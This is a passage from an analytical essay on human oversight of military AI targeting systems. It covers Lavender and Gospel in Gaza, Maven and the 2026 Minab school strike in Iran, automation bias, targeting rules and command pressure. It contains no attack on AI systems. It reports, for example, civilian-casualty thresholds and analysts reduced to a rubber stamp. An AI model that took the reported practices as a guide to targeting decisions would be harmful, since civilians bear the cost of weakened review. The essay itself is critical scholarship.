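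Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that Oko was new and did not fully trust it, and ground radar, a different kind of sensor, had not confirmed the launches. His distrust was therefore justified by what he knew at the time, not just by how things turned out, though he admitted that he had been far from certain.

A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, which gave Petrov minutes to think and his superiors a little time to correct him. His job was to report an attack, not to launch a response, so doubting the alarm did not commit the country to anything irreversible. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire at what appeared to be a missile heading straight for them, and they had no data link to show them the wider air picture.

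### From fixed rules to learned models

Patriot, Aegis and Oko followed rules written by engineers. Ding argues that their history still applies to military AI, which will also reach its users as contractor-built software. The human difficulties probably carry over best. People will still struggle to stay alert through long quiet periods, and short deadlines will still make approval the default.

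The technical lessons apply less well to learned models. The British inquiry could read Patriot's criteria, see which ones the Tornado had met and recommend narrower ones. A learned model usually has no such list, so investigators would have to infer the cause of an error from tests. Written criteria also let an instructor warn a crew that a descending aircraft with a failed transponder may look like a missile. Maven's developers had no such rules from which to predict its trouble with Philippine jungle.

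ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which treats Aegis and Patriot as forerunners of AI weapons, describes brittleness and opacity as design problems rather than operator problems. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is fielded. Patriot only partly supports this, because the Army changed crew training and the Air Force changed the firing rules without replacing the system.

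Air-defence errors are also unusually easy to discover. The loss of a friendly jet leads to an inquiry, whereas a targeting cell may never learn that it chose the wrong person. But the targeting cell often has more time. How long a Patriot crew has to decide depends on the missile's speed, while the time for reviewing a name or a building on a target list depends much more on the rules commanders choose.

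## How targeting rules set the amount of human review

A targeting cell often has more time than a Patriot crew, but its analysts can't use that time however they like. Commanders and lawyers set rules beforehand for how much evidence a target needs, who must approve it and how many civilians a strike may be expected to kill. By changing these rules, they can shift effective authority to a machine without altering the software or anyone's trust in it.

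### Where software enters the joint targeting cycle

The United States and NATO use similar six-phase versions of the joint targeting cycle. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, the legal scholars Dorsey and Bo (2025) examine what these systems do within the cycle, using Israel's reported practice since October 2023 as their case. They argue that the systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, rather than merely assisting people as is commonly thought, and that this can limit or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions.

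A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff calls the first phase "End State and Commander's Objectives". The commander decides what the operation is for and which kinds of target would serve that purpose. Little use of AI has been reported in this phase, but the kinds of target chosen determine how much work follows. Analysts can investigate a few dozen senior officers by hand, but not every member of an armed group.

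The second phase is target development and prioritisation. Staff identify possible targets, check the intelligence, confirm that an attack would be lawful and rank the results. Lavender, Gospel and Maven's image detection belong mainly to this phase. Wolf separates two steps within it. First, someone decides which class of people the force may attack, such as members of a certain group. Then a person or a machine sorts individuals into or out of that class. He found no indication that Lavender had a substantial part in the first step.

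In the third phase, capabilities analysis, staff match weapons to targets and estimate civilian harm. Software can supply both the weapon options and the estimate. In the fourth phase, the commander approves or refuses the strike and assigns forces to it. This is the clearest exercise of formal authority in the cycle, but most of what the commander sees by then comes from the second and third phases.

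The fifth phase covers mission planning and the strike, including finding and tracking the target. AI-DSS can add a step here. A soldier who sees an enemy in uniform knows at once that he is a fighter and where he is, but when a system picks a name out of phone records, someone must later find that person and confirm their identity. If this step fails, a careful decision about the target is wasted. Wolf cites the Kosovo war attack on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the attackers mistook for a different building.

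In the last phase, staff assess what the strike did. If they establish only that the building collapsed, they won't discover that the name was wrong.

### What the law requires

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places several duties on the people who plan or approve an attack. The principle of distinction requires them to attack only military objectives, fighters, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. If they are unsure whether a person is a civilian, they must presume that the person is one. They must take feasible precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

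The main text on targeting is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Israel and the United States have not ratified it, but Wolf thinks the duty to verify targets is probably part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty.

The law does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status, or how many minutes of checking are enough. Wolf argues that a precaution is feasible, and therefore compulsory, when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage. Suppose an extra check would halve the number of wrong recommendations. It would remove 100 errors per 1,000 recommendations from a system that is wrong 20% of the time, but only five from a system that is wrong 1% of the time. The law could therefore require the check for the first system and not for the second, even if it takes the same time for both.

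On this reading, the law requires less review when a system is more accurate, just as a superior in Aghion and Tirole's model does best to check a better adviser less. The argument works only if the force knows the system's error rate, so Wolf lists measuring it as the first precaution. If the rate is extremely high and reviewers don't correct the errors, he writes, using the system at all may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

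Proportionality is harder to turn into a procedure because the commander must weigh each attack on its own facts. Two strikes that would each kill five civilians can differ legally if one would stop a rocket launch and the other would kill an off-duty guard.

### Six settings that commanders control

Armed forces turn these duties into working rules. Six settings in those rules largely determine what a reviewer can change: the score threshold, the required corroboration, the approver's rank, the permitted civilian harm, the time allowed for review and the target quota.

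The score threshold determines who comes up for review, and lowering it adds weaker cases.

Corroboration is the evidence a reviewer must find beyond the machine's output. Suppose a system flags 100 people, 90 of whom are fighters. A reviewer who looks for human intelligence, such as an informant's report, has a 60 percent chance of finding a source that supports a correct flag and a 20 percent chance of finding one that supports a wrong flag. The chances of finding a second, independent source are the same.

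| Sources required | Fighters approved | Civilians approved |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 32 | 0.4 |
| One | 54 | 2 |
| None | 90 | 10 |

Dropping the requirement from two sources to one adds 22 fighters and fewer than two civilians. Dropping it from one to none adds 36 fighters and eight civilians. The first change might be defensible in a war where missing fighters has serious consequences, but the second removes the reviewer's only means of finding mistakes. The two-source rule rejects nearly two-thirds of the sound recommendations, so a force can build algorithm aversion into its rules as easily as automation bias.

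The approver's rank often depends on the expected civilian harm. In the US-led campaign against Islamic State, commanders had to ask a superior to approve any strike expected to kill more civilians than a set number, called the "non-combatant casualty value". General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, said the value was typically zero for a low-level enemy commander. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians required special permission from the head of US Central Command. The value determined who had to decide, and a strike below it could still be disproportionate.

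Higher-ranking officers have more power to reject a target but usually see less of the evidence. They can compensate by asking how analysts reached a conclusion, provided the file shows whether it came from an analyst or an algorithm.

When commanders set a daily quota of targets and the number of analysts, they also set the average time available to review each target. Five analysts who each work ten hours a day and must review 100 targets have half an hour per target. If the quota rises to 1,000, they have three minutes, even if the written procedure still calls for a thorough review.

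### How Lavender reportedly selected people

The most detailed public account of these settings in use is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. A second account, by Elizabeth Dwoskin in The Washington Post (December 2024; also published in the NZ Herald), draws on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems.

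In earlier wars, according to Abraham's sources, the Israeli military used the term "human target" only for senior militants, whom it could kill at home even with civilians nearby. Analysts confirmed each one's role, address and movements by hand. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people and abducted 240 on 7 October 2023, the military extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members and did not know who many of them were. This first-phase decision created work that only software could do in the time available.

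Lavender's developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it then scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. According to the Post, a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, said that staff ranked the results and chose the cut-off score.

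Some people who are not fighters also have these characteristics. +972 Magazine's sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once been a militant's. A senior officer identified as B. said that most mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else.

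About two weeks into the war, analysts checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The military then approved sweeping use of the lists. From then on, the sources said, they had to treat Lavender's classification of someone as a militant essentially as an order and no longer had to examine the reasons or the raw intelligence behind it.

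The random check was a sensible precaution, and a sample of 300 would give a margin of error of only about three or four percentage points. But the check measured affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than being a lawful target, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government and employed police and civil defence workers. It is unclear what the analysts compared the names with, given how little Israel knew about junior members before the war.

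The result also applied only to the threshold in use at the time. B. said that on days with too few targets, the military attacked at a lower threshold, and that his superiors constantly demanded more targets. When the definition of a Hamas operative was broader, the system returned "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". Precision would have fallen below 90 percent at those times, and no second sample has been reported.

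At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people as potential targets. If 10 percent of those markings were wrong, about 3,700 of the people did not belong to Hamas. The military did not attack everyone on the list, and nobody has published how many it did attack.

According to the sources, the only check required before bombing a suspected junior militant's home was to confirm that the target was male. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a female target meant that the system had made a mistake. B. said that he could confirm a target's sex by listening to a voice, which took about 20 seconds, and that he did dozens of these checks a day. He considered the most common mistake to be that the phone had been given to someone else, which the check could not detect if the recipient was a man or a boy. One source said that Lavender marked some minors.

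The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed Israel's target centre early in the war, and that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or Gospel took between three minutes and five hours. If 300 people had split 37,000 files equally, each would have needed 41 minutes at 20 seconds per file, about six hours at three minutes per file, and 77 eight-hour days at five hours per file. The calculation combines figures from separate reports, and not all 300 soldiers vetted targets. Still, a staff of that size could not have carefully reviewed a list that long during the opening weeks.

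### From a name to a home

The military used systems other than Lavender to locate people. Its surveillance systems linked them to their family homes, and tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a marked person seemed to have arrived. +972 Magazine's sources said that the military bombed suspected militants at home, usually at night, because they were easiest to find there. On several occasions, it destroyed a home while the target was elsewhere, because nobody had verified his location in real time.

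The same sources said that in the first weeks, the military allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. It applied this limit to all of them without weighing each one's importance against the people in his house. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after the first week, which made attacks difficult because families were often at home, and that it later rose again. For some senior commanders, the military accepted more than 100 civilian deaths.

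Under Gersten's American casualty value, a difficult case went to a higher officer, but under the limit that Abraham's sources describe, nobody had to treat a case as difficult. If their account is right, the military used one number in place of thousands of separate proportionality judgments.

A limit on civilian casualties also requires someone to estimate how many civilians are present. A soldier told the Post about an order to estimate casualties for a campaign against roughly 50 buildings in northern Gaza. His unit counted the phones connected to a nearby mast to estimate how many people were in a district, then divided that estimate by the district's normal population to get an occupancy rate. If the rate was 25 percent or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

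The method missed phones that were switched off and children without phones. It also applied a district's average to individual buildings. A district could be 25 percent occupied with three buildings empty and a fourth full, and all four would get a green light. The soldier thought that telephoning residents would have been more accurate, though much slower. Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly concluded that four digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

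### Gospel and the supply of buildings

Gospel, known in Hebrew as Habsora, recommends places as targets. According to the Post, it combines the outputs of hundreds of predictive algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military sites. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. A former officer said the tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

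An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a list of locations ready for attack. Before the war, analysts needed at least two independent sources for each entry, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the new system produced 100 a day.

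The Israeli military has publicised this speed. Dawn quotes the military's statement that Gospel allows "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace" while improving the intelligence. In November 2023 the military announced that the system had helped it hit 12,000 targets. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report in which a former intelligence officer called the system "a mass assassination factory".

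Neither description shows how many of the targets were valid. Software could well be better than tired analysts at finding a buried launcher in satellite images, and the same 100 recommendations a day could be excellent or poor intelligence. Senior commanders had trouble telling which, because the reports they received did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former official told the Post that he wasn't sure even the person who prepared the report knew.

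### The Israeli military's account

In a statement published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) disputes media claims that Gospel and Lavender select targets autonomously. A military spokesman quoted by Space War described Lavender as a database "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". He said directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve it. In its response to the Guardian, the IDF said it attacks only military targets and follows the rules of proportionality and precautions. In the version of that response in the AI Incident Database, the IDF also rejects any claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

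The three accounts differ most on what happened after Lavender flagged someone.

| | +972 Magazine's sources | The Post's sources | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence required beyond the score | Confirmation that a junior target was male | Two pieces of human intelligence, then one; at times only that the target was male, or nothing | Independent analysis of every target |
| Time for review | About 20 seconds | Three minutes to five hours, for Lavender and Gospel | — |
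| Expected civilian deaths | Fixed limit, usually 15 or 20 for a junior militant | About 15 for a low-level member, according to the group Breaking the Silence | Individual assessment of each attack |

Parts of these accounts are compatible. A rule that two officers must approve every target concerns formal authority, and officers can follow it in 20 seconds. The military is also describing its directives and the sources what they saw, so the accounts may differ because practice departed from the directives. But a requirement for independent analysis is incompatible with a protocol under which officers checked only whether the target was male. Either the sources are wrong about the protocol, or the military's description does not cover those weeks.

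The Post's investigation makes it less likely that Abraham's sources invented the practice, since the Post's sources also described checking only a target's sex. It also suggests that the practice was not universal. Both reports relied mostly on unnamed people, who may have seen only what their own unit did, and some of them could have spoken to both newspapers.

Abraham's sources also disagree about dates. One said the military bombed junior militants on a large scale for at most the first two weeks of the war. Others said the military approved the use of Lavender's lists about two weeks in and began tracking everyone on them weeks later. If the first source is right, much of that bombing happened before the approval that is supposed to explain it.

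RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, found no indication that the military had a process to correct the model while using it. Reviewers' rejections would be the obvious source of corrections, but a reviewer who checks only a target's sex rejects very few targets.

### Deference by rule and deference by bias

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In a footnote citing the Post's investigation, they write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement.

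The Post's reporting only partly supports this. A rule change reduced the required human intelligence from two pieces to one. One of the newspaper's sources thought this reasonable in wartime but said, "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work." An intelligence officer also described poorly trained soldiers who attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. He presented this as cutting corners, which suggests that no rule allowed it.

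The +972 article gives better evidence for accepted confidence levels, although Kahn and colleagues doubt its account of hurried operators. Its sources say that accuracy was measured at 90 percent, that this was judged to be enough, and that officers were told to act on the output. One said that "mistakes were treated statistically". These officers were hurried because the rules gave them almost nothing to check, so the explanations based on haste and on accepted confidence levels are compatible.

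Obeying a rule is still different from trusting a machine. An analyst who must approve every male above a certain score does not need to judge the system's reliability. She could think Lavender was terrible and approve the same names as a colleague who thought it infallible. Kahn and colleagues generally attribute excessive deference to human error, but they make an exception for cases like this, where procedures require operators to follow recommendations without critical thought.

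Researchers could separate the effect of the rule from automation bias by lifting the rule. They would give the same analysts more time, access to the underlying intelligence and permission to refuse, and include some recommendations known to be wrong. If the analysts began to reject those, the rule had caused the deference, but if they kept approving them, automation bias had contributed too. Nobody has published such a test for Lavender.

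B.'s account suggests that trust and rules both played a part. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", which describes the effect of the rule. He also said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That may have been a fair judgment, since grief and anger can also distort a human analyst's decisions.

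He also recalled that analysts checked more at first, but checked only the target's sex after they found that the system was usually right. People in the studies Lyell and Coiera reviewed also checked less when their aid was constantly accurate. In Israel's case, the reduced check apparently became the protocol, so even a sceptical new analyst would have had to follow it. Training analysts to recognise automation bias would not have added any checks to that protocol.

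Whatever the reason for the analysts' deference, Lavender's output rather than their judgment determined which men the military treated as militants. If the reports are right, commanders transferred authority over that decision to the system when they approved its lists for sweeping use and reduced the required checks. They kept control over policy, because they could raise the threshold or restore the checks at any time. By accepting a 10 percent error rate, they also decided roughly what share of mistakes to tolerate, but neither they nor the analysts decided which men would be misidentified.

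Officers much lower in the chain of command made some of these choices. One told +972 Magazine that he once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level to make.

Commanders also showed automation bias if they assumed that the 90 percent figure still held after they lowered the threshold. If they knew precision would fall and accepted it, they made a policy choice, which could be unlawful without being a cognitive error. One of Abraham's sources defended the practice as such a choice, saying that verifying a junior militant was not worth an officer's time and that the military was willing to accept the resulting mistakes and civilian deaths.

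Rules can also keep people from following sound advice. When the US Air Force stopped Patriot batteries from firing without its permission in 2003, a crew that correctly believed a missile warning still could not act on it in time. The rule, rather than an aversion to algorithms, held such a crew back, just as orders rather than automation bias can lead an analyst to accept a system's output.

### When every target is lawful

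Nearly all of this debate concerns mistakes. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) argues that AI-DSS could greatly increase destruction even if every recommendation were correct. Shereshevsky, an Israeli law scholar whose experiment on strike approvals found no automation bias, sees a deeper risk in the number of targets these systems can produce.

His argument, developed with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, starts from the fact that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. Armies have always left many lawful targets alone, either out of moral or practical restraint or because they could not find them. A human process might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system might generate 50 in a day. When targets are no longer scarce, an army can come much closer to the maximum destruction the law allows.

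A rough calculation supports his emphasis on scale. One of Abraham's sources gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. Suppose an army bombs 100 such houses, kills everyone inside, and has identified the right man in 90 of them. It kills 90 militants and 1,010 civilians, including the ten men it misidentified. With a perfect classifier, it would have spared the 110 people in the ten wrong houses but still killed 900 civilians. In this example, the limit on civilian deaths and the decision to attack junior militants at home matter far more than the classifier's errors. Some of the attacks on correctly identified militants might also be disproportionate, and therefore unlawful even though the target was lawful.

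Reports from Gaza partly support the argument. According to the Post, Israel's target bank ran low early in the war, and Gospel refilled it quickly enough for the bombing to continue. A source told +972 Magazine that if one attack did not go ahead, the staff moved on to the next: "You have another 36,000 waiting." But another source said that the attacks on junior militants stopped mainly because the military wanted to save bombs, which suggests that the supply of munitions can limit a campaign even when there are plenty of targets.

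Supporters of the technology, however, see its speed as an advantage. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, told the Post that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer people will die. That may be true when the targets are launchers or commanders whose loss would end the fighting sooner. The argument is less persuasive for junior members whom the military itself considered too unimportant for an expensive bomb.

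Shereshevsky acknowledges that his argument is theoretical. A state fighting an enemy it hates might cause as much destruction without AI by striking whatever targets its analysts could find, and he calls for research on the question. He and Shany suggest stricter proportionality rules for strikes that rely on AI-DSS. The law could presume such a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or allow these strikes only against high-value targets. He warns that such rules might encourage the defending side to place more of its fighters among civilians. A fixed number could also become a quota of acceptable deaths, which is how Abraham's sources describe the limit of 15 or 20.

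## How political and command pressure reduces review

In Gaza, the superiors of the officers who set targeting rules reportedly kept demanding more targets. Such pressure usually gives reviewers shorter deadlines or longer target lists, which can reduce review even if the written rules stay the same. The best-documented example is the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, although much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials.

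### Speed and strike counts

Speed has military value because a missile launcher may drive off soon after firing, and a force that needs an hour to approve a strike will often strike after it has left. If the enemy speeds up too, there is even less time to approve a strike, and neither side can safely slow its approvals unless the other does the same. Hurrying gains much less against buildings, because they do not move.

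Superiors also need to judge a targeting staff, and strikes are easy to count. Suppose a staff has 6,000 minutes a day to review recommendations, 90 percent of which are correct. If it spends five minutes on each, it reviews 1,200 and catches a fifth of the errors, so it approves 1,080 correct strikes and 96 wrong ones. If it spends 30 minutes on each, it reviews 200 and catches four-fifths of the errors, so it approves 180 correct strikes and four wrong ones.

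The faster method produces 1,176 strikes, 96 of them wrong, and the slower one produces 184. The faster method may also be the better choice. If a wrong strike does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the faster method is still much better, and the slower one becomes better only when the ratio is nearly ten. But a commander whose superiors look only at the strike count will prefer the faster method however much harm wrong strikes do, because they add to the total just as correct ones do.

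The example assumes an endless supply of equally valuable targets. Once a force has hit the important ones, faster targeting adds only less valuable strikes, but mistakes do as much harm as before.

### The moral crumple zone

An officer's incentives can also differ from what a strike's harms and benefits would justify. If a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, then by the threshold formula the officer should approve only when the chance of being right is above 90 percent. But suppose superiors notice every sound target an officer holds up and discover only one wrong strike in ten. If they punish a discovered wrong strike nine times as heavily as a delay, the average penalty for a wrong approval is only 0.9 times the penalty for a delay. Approving is then safer for the officer whenever the chance of being right is above 47 percent.

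When a mistake is discovered, the blame may fall on someone who had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light misled operators about a valve that had stuck open, and much of the blame fell on them. The Vincennes investigation fits the same pattern, since it refers to the captain many times and never to the contractor.

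A moral crumple zone can lead to too much or too little deference to the system's recommendations. Commanders and contractors who expect the last person to approve a strike to take the blame have less reason to pay for better data or more reviewers. The approver may start refusing sound recommendations if most wrong approvals are discovered and heavily punished, but if few are discovered, it is safer for the approver to approve recommendations as fast as they arrive.

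### Maven's rise and smaller staffs

Supporters of the Maven Smart System often compare the 18th Airborne Corps' 20 people with the 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. The comparison includes no error rate for either group, so it is evidence of efficiency but doesn't show that review was careful.

Drew Cukor estimated that staff without such tools spent 97 percent of their time collecting data, which makes a large reduction in staff plausible. By a rough calculation, 2,000 people spending the other 3 percent of their time on analysis would do as much of it as 60 people who did nothing else. Even if Maven removed all the data collection, 20 people would have only a third of that time. With 1,000 targets and a ten-hour day, they would have 12 minutes to analyze each target instead of 36.

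Cukor was not describing that particular cell, and Maven also does some of the analysis, so the true loss could be much smaller. But the calculation shows how a tool can free analysts from tedious work and still leave them less time for each target, if commanders use the saving for smaller staffs and more targets instead of longer reviews.

In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, a status that gives a system an established place in the defence budget. That makes it easier for commanders to plan staffing around the software, and harder to return to slower methods if it performs poorly.

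Maven was already in heavy use by then. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in Iran on 28 February, the first day of the war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. The targets struck were not necessarily the ones Claude suggested, even though the numbers are similar.

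The military had drawn up at least some of the target lists in advance, so the rate of a thousand strikes in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, does not show how long officers had to review each target. A letter of 24 July to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), refers to "preselected lists of targets" used in the initial strikes and says that the Minab school was on lists of verified targets.

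According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference on 12 March that US forces in Iran had used Maven to combine data and match targets with units. He said they had also used it to propose courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

Officials who have publicly backed a system may find it harder to slow its use or admit its faults. There is no direct evidence that anyone cut review to protect Maven's reputation. The better-documented pressure in the Iran war came from demands for targets.

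### How the school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school occupied a building that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, an account by the Turkish news site Harici of a CNN report from July 2026. The base was still in use, and was less than 100 yards from the school according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

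The school's existence was public knowledge. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, cites a Reuters investigation that found years of photographs of the pupils online. The school's coloured walls were visible in satellite images as early as 2018, and an image from December 2025 shows dozens of children in the yard.

An American analyst also noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a digital tool not connected to the official targeting database, so the information did not reach the commanders. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school. The Philadelphia Inquirer published the AP's account as *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

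The official database was the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and relies on people entering data by hand. The Pentagon has been replacing it with MARS, an AI-supported system, but is years behind schedule. Officers at US Central Command worked out the strike's coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to a New York Times report quoted by Airwars.

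Both databases carried warnings that the information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, and two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency". A target needed a senior officer's approval to go on a strike list, so someone with formal authority had the chance to reject it.

The analysts had thousands of records to update before the war. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), an account of the CNN report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets in the last days before the war and for weeks after it began. The analysts started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile weapons that posed the most immediate threat, which was sensible because a launcher's recorded position can go out of date within hours. But commanders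 then approved fixed sites that the analysts had not reached, some with information more than ten years old.

### The strike and its casualties

The first bombs fell on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. on 28 February, a school day in Iran. Staff at the school began calling parents to come and collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that all schools would close. Some children were still waiting when a missile hit the school, at about 11:16 by one teacher's account. A second missile followed less than a minute later.

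The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound, according to the Associated Press, which could not establish how many munitions struck the school. A video that the investigative group Bellingcat traced to Minab shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the IRGC facility, with smoke already rising near the school. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

Death tolls vary partly because many bodies were hard to identify. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026) on 13 July, a group of senators wrote that if the reported toll is true, this was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. Iranian state media gave a still higher figure, which Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

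| Source | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| Senators' letter, U.S. Senate | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Iranian state media, quoted by Cohen | 182 | 168 |

The figure of 168 children is almost certainly too high. The prosecutor first gave 168 as the total for all victims, then revised it to 156, including a six-month-old fetus. Airwars's minimum of 157 is the firmest of these figures because Airwars matched it to individual names. Airwars also recorded at least 95 people injured.

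### What the US military has acknowledged

President Trump's administration first blamed Iran for the strike on the school without giving evidence, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). By 11 March, a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault, an unnamed official told NPR (*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, Wyoming Public Media, 2026). Sources told The Washington Post that the school was on a US target list, probably because of an intelligence error (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

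A general from outside Central Command led the formal investigation. Members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) noted in mid-July that the Pentagon had still issued no official statement about the strike. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

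Named officials have been more cautious in public than the unnamed sources. The military said the attack "correlated" with US strikes on an IRGC base. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told the Senate that a US bomb may have destroyed the school. In July Trump conceded that old intelligence or a US mistake was possible, but said he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

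According to the Miami Herald, Cooper also testified that this was the only civilian casualty incident he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes. The newspaper notes that investigations by human rights groups and the press contradict such a near-perfect record. A commander's count of known mistakes depends on how hard the military looks for them. After a strike, US forces normally assess the damage in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the strike hit the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence.

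Cohen's three sources said that commanders had not ordered the third stage for Minab by early July, and called this unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. They also said that Central Command had restricted investigators' interview findings to a handful of officers, although the findings could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. If that is right, the people who most needed to reassess their trust in the target database did not receive the evidence.

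A US official gave Cohen a different explanation. The official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, that the two could not run together, and that the delay occurred because the failures went back years and involved several layers. One of Cohen's sources disagreed, saying that the two could run together and that the Pentagon was in "damage control".

The sources also pointed to a precedent from 2025, when a third-stage DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The finding angered the White House and Hegseth, and the DIA's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Officers could have learned from this dispute that careful review after a strike carries a personal risk, even though the dispute was not about AI or civilian deaths.

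### Stale intelligence

Stale intelligence is the best-supported explanation for the strike. Several news organisations heard it from their own sources, and satellite images confirm that the fence was there by 2016. No published evidence supports the main rival account, that an Iranian missile hit the school. The Pentagon also knew about the general problem. A Sky News investigation, as summarised by the investigative journalism network GIJN, found years of internal warnings about outdated targeting data.

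But stale intelligence explains only how the mistake got into the target list. Records go out of date in every war, so the databases carried warnings. The other explanations are about why nobody caught the mistake in time.

### Command haste

The evidence that commanders knowingly skipped the check comes mainly from CNN's sources, and Central Command declined to comment on it. If the sources are right, haste probably mattered a great deal. An analyst who opened the December 2025 image would have had a good chance of seeing the children, but might have missed them because the school stood next to a real base and people often see what they expect.

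A Patriot crew has to decide before the missile arrives, but political leaders chose the day this war began, so the military could have left the unchecked buildings until later. There may have been good reasons to hit a naval base near the Strait of Hormuz on the first day, before its forces could disperse, but someone still had to check which buildings belonged to it.

The checks would have taken a lot of work, but not an impossible amount. As a hypothetical example, if a basic look at recent imagery took half an hour per site, 50 analysts could check 1,000 sites in one ten-hour day. A full review would take much longer, but even the basic look could have found the fence and the playground.

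Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Wolf's feasibility test, which weighs the benefit to civilians against the burden on the military, supports that conclusion because checking a fixed building takes unusually little effort.

The warnings may have been less useful than they seem. If most of the fixed sites carried one, commanders could tell from it that the list as a whole was unreliable, but not which building was the school. People who see the same warning on hundreds of records may also stop paying attention to it. However, CNN's sources describe a deliberate choice to save time, not a failure to notice the warnings.

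### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

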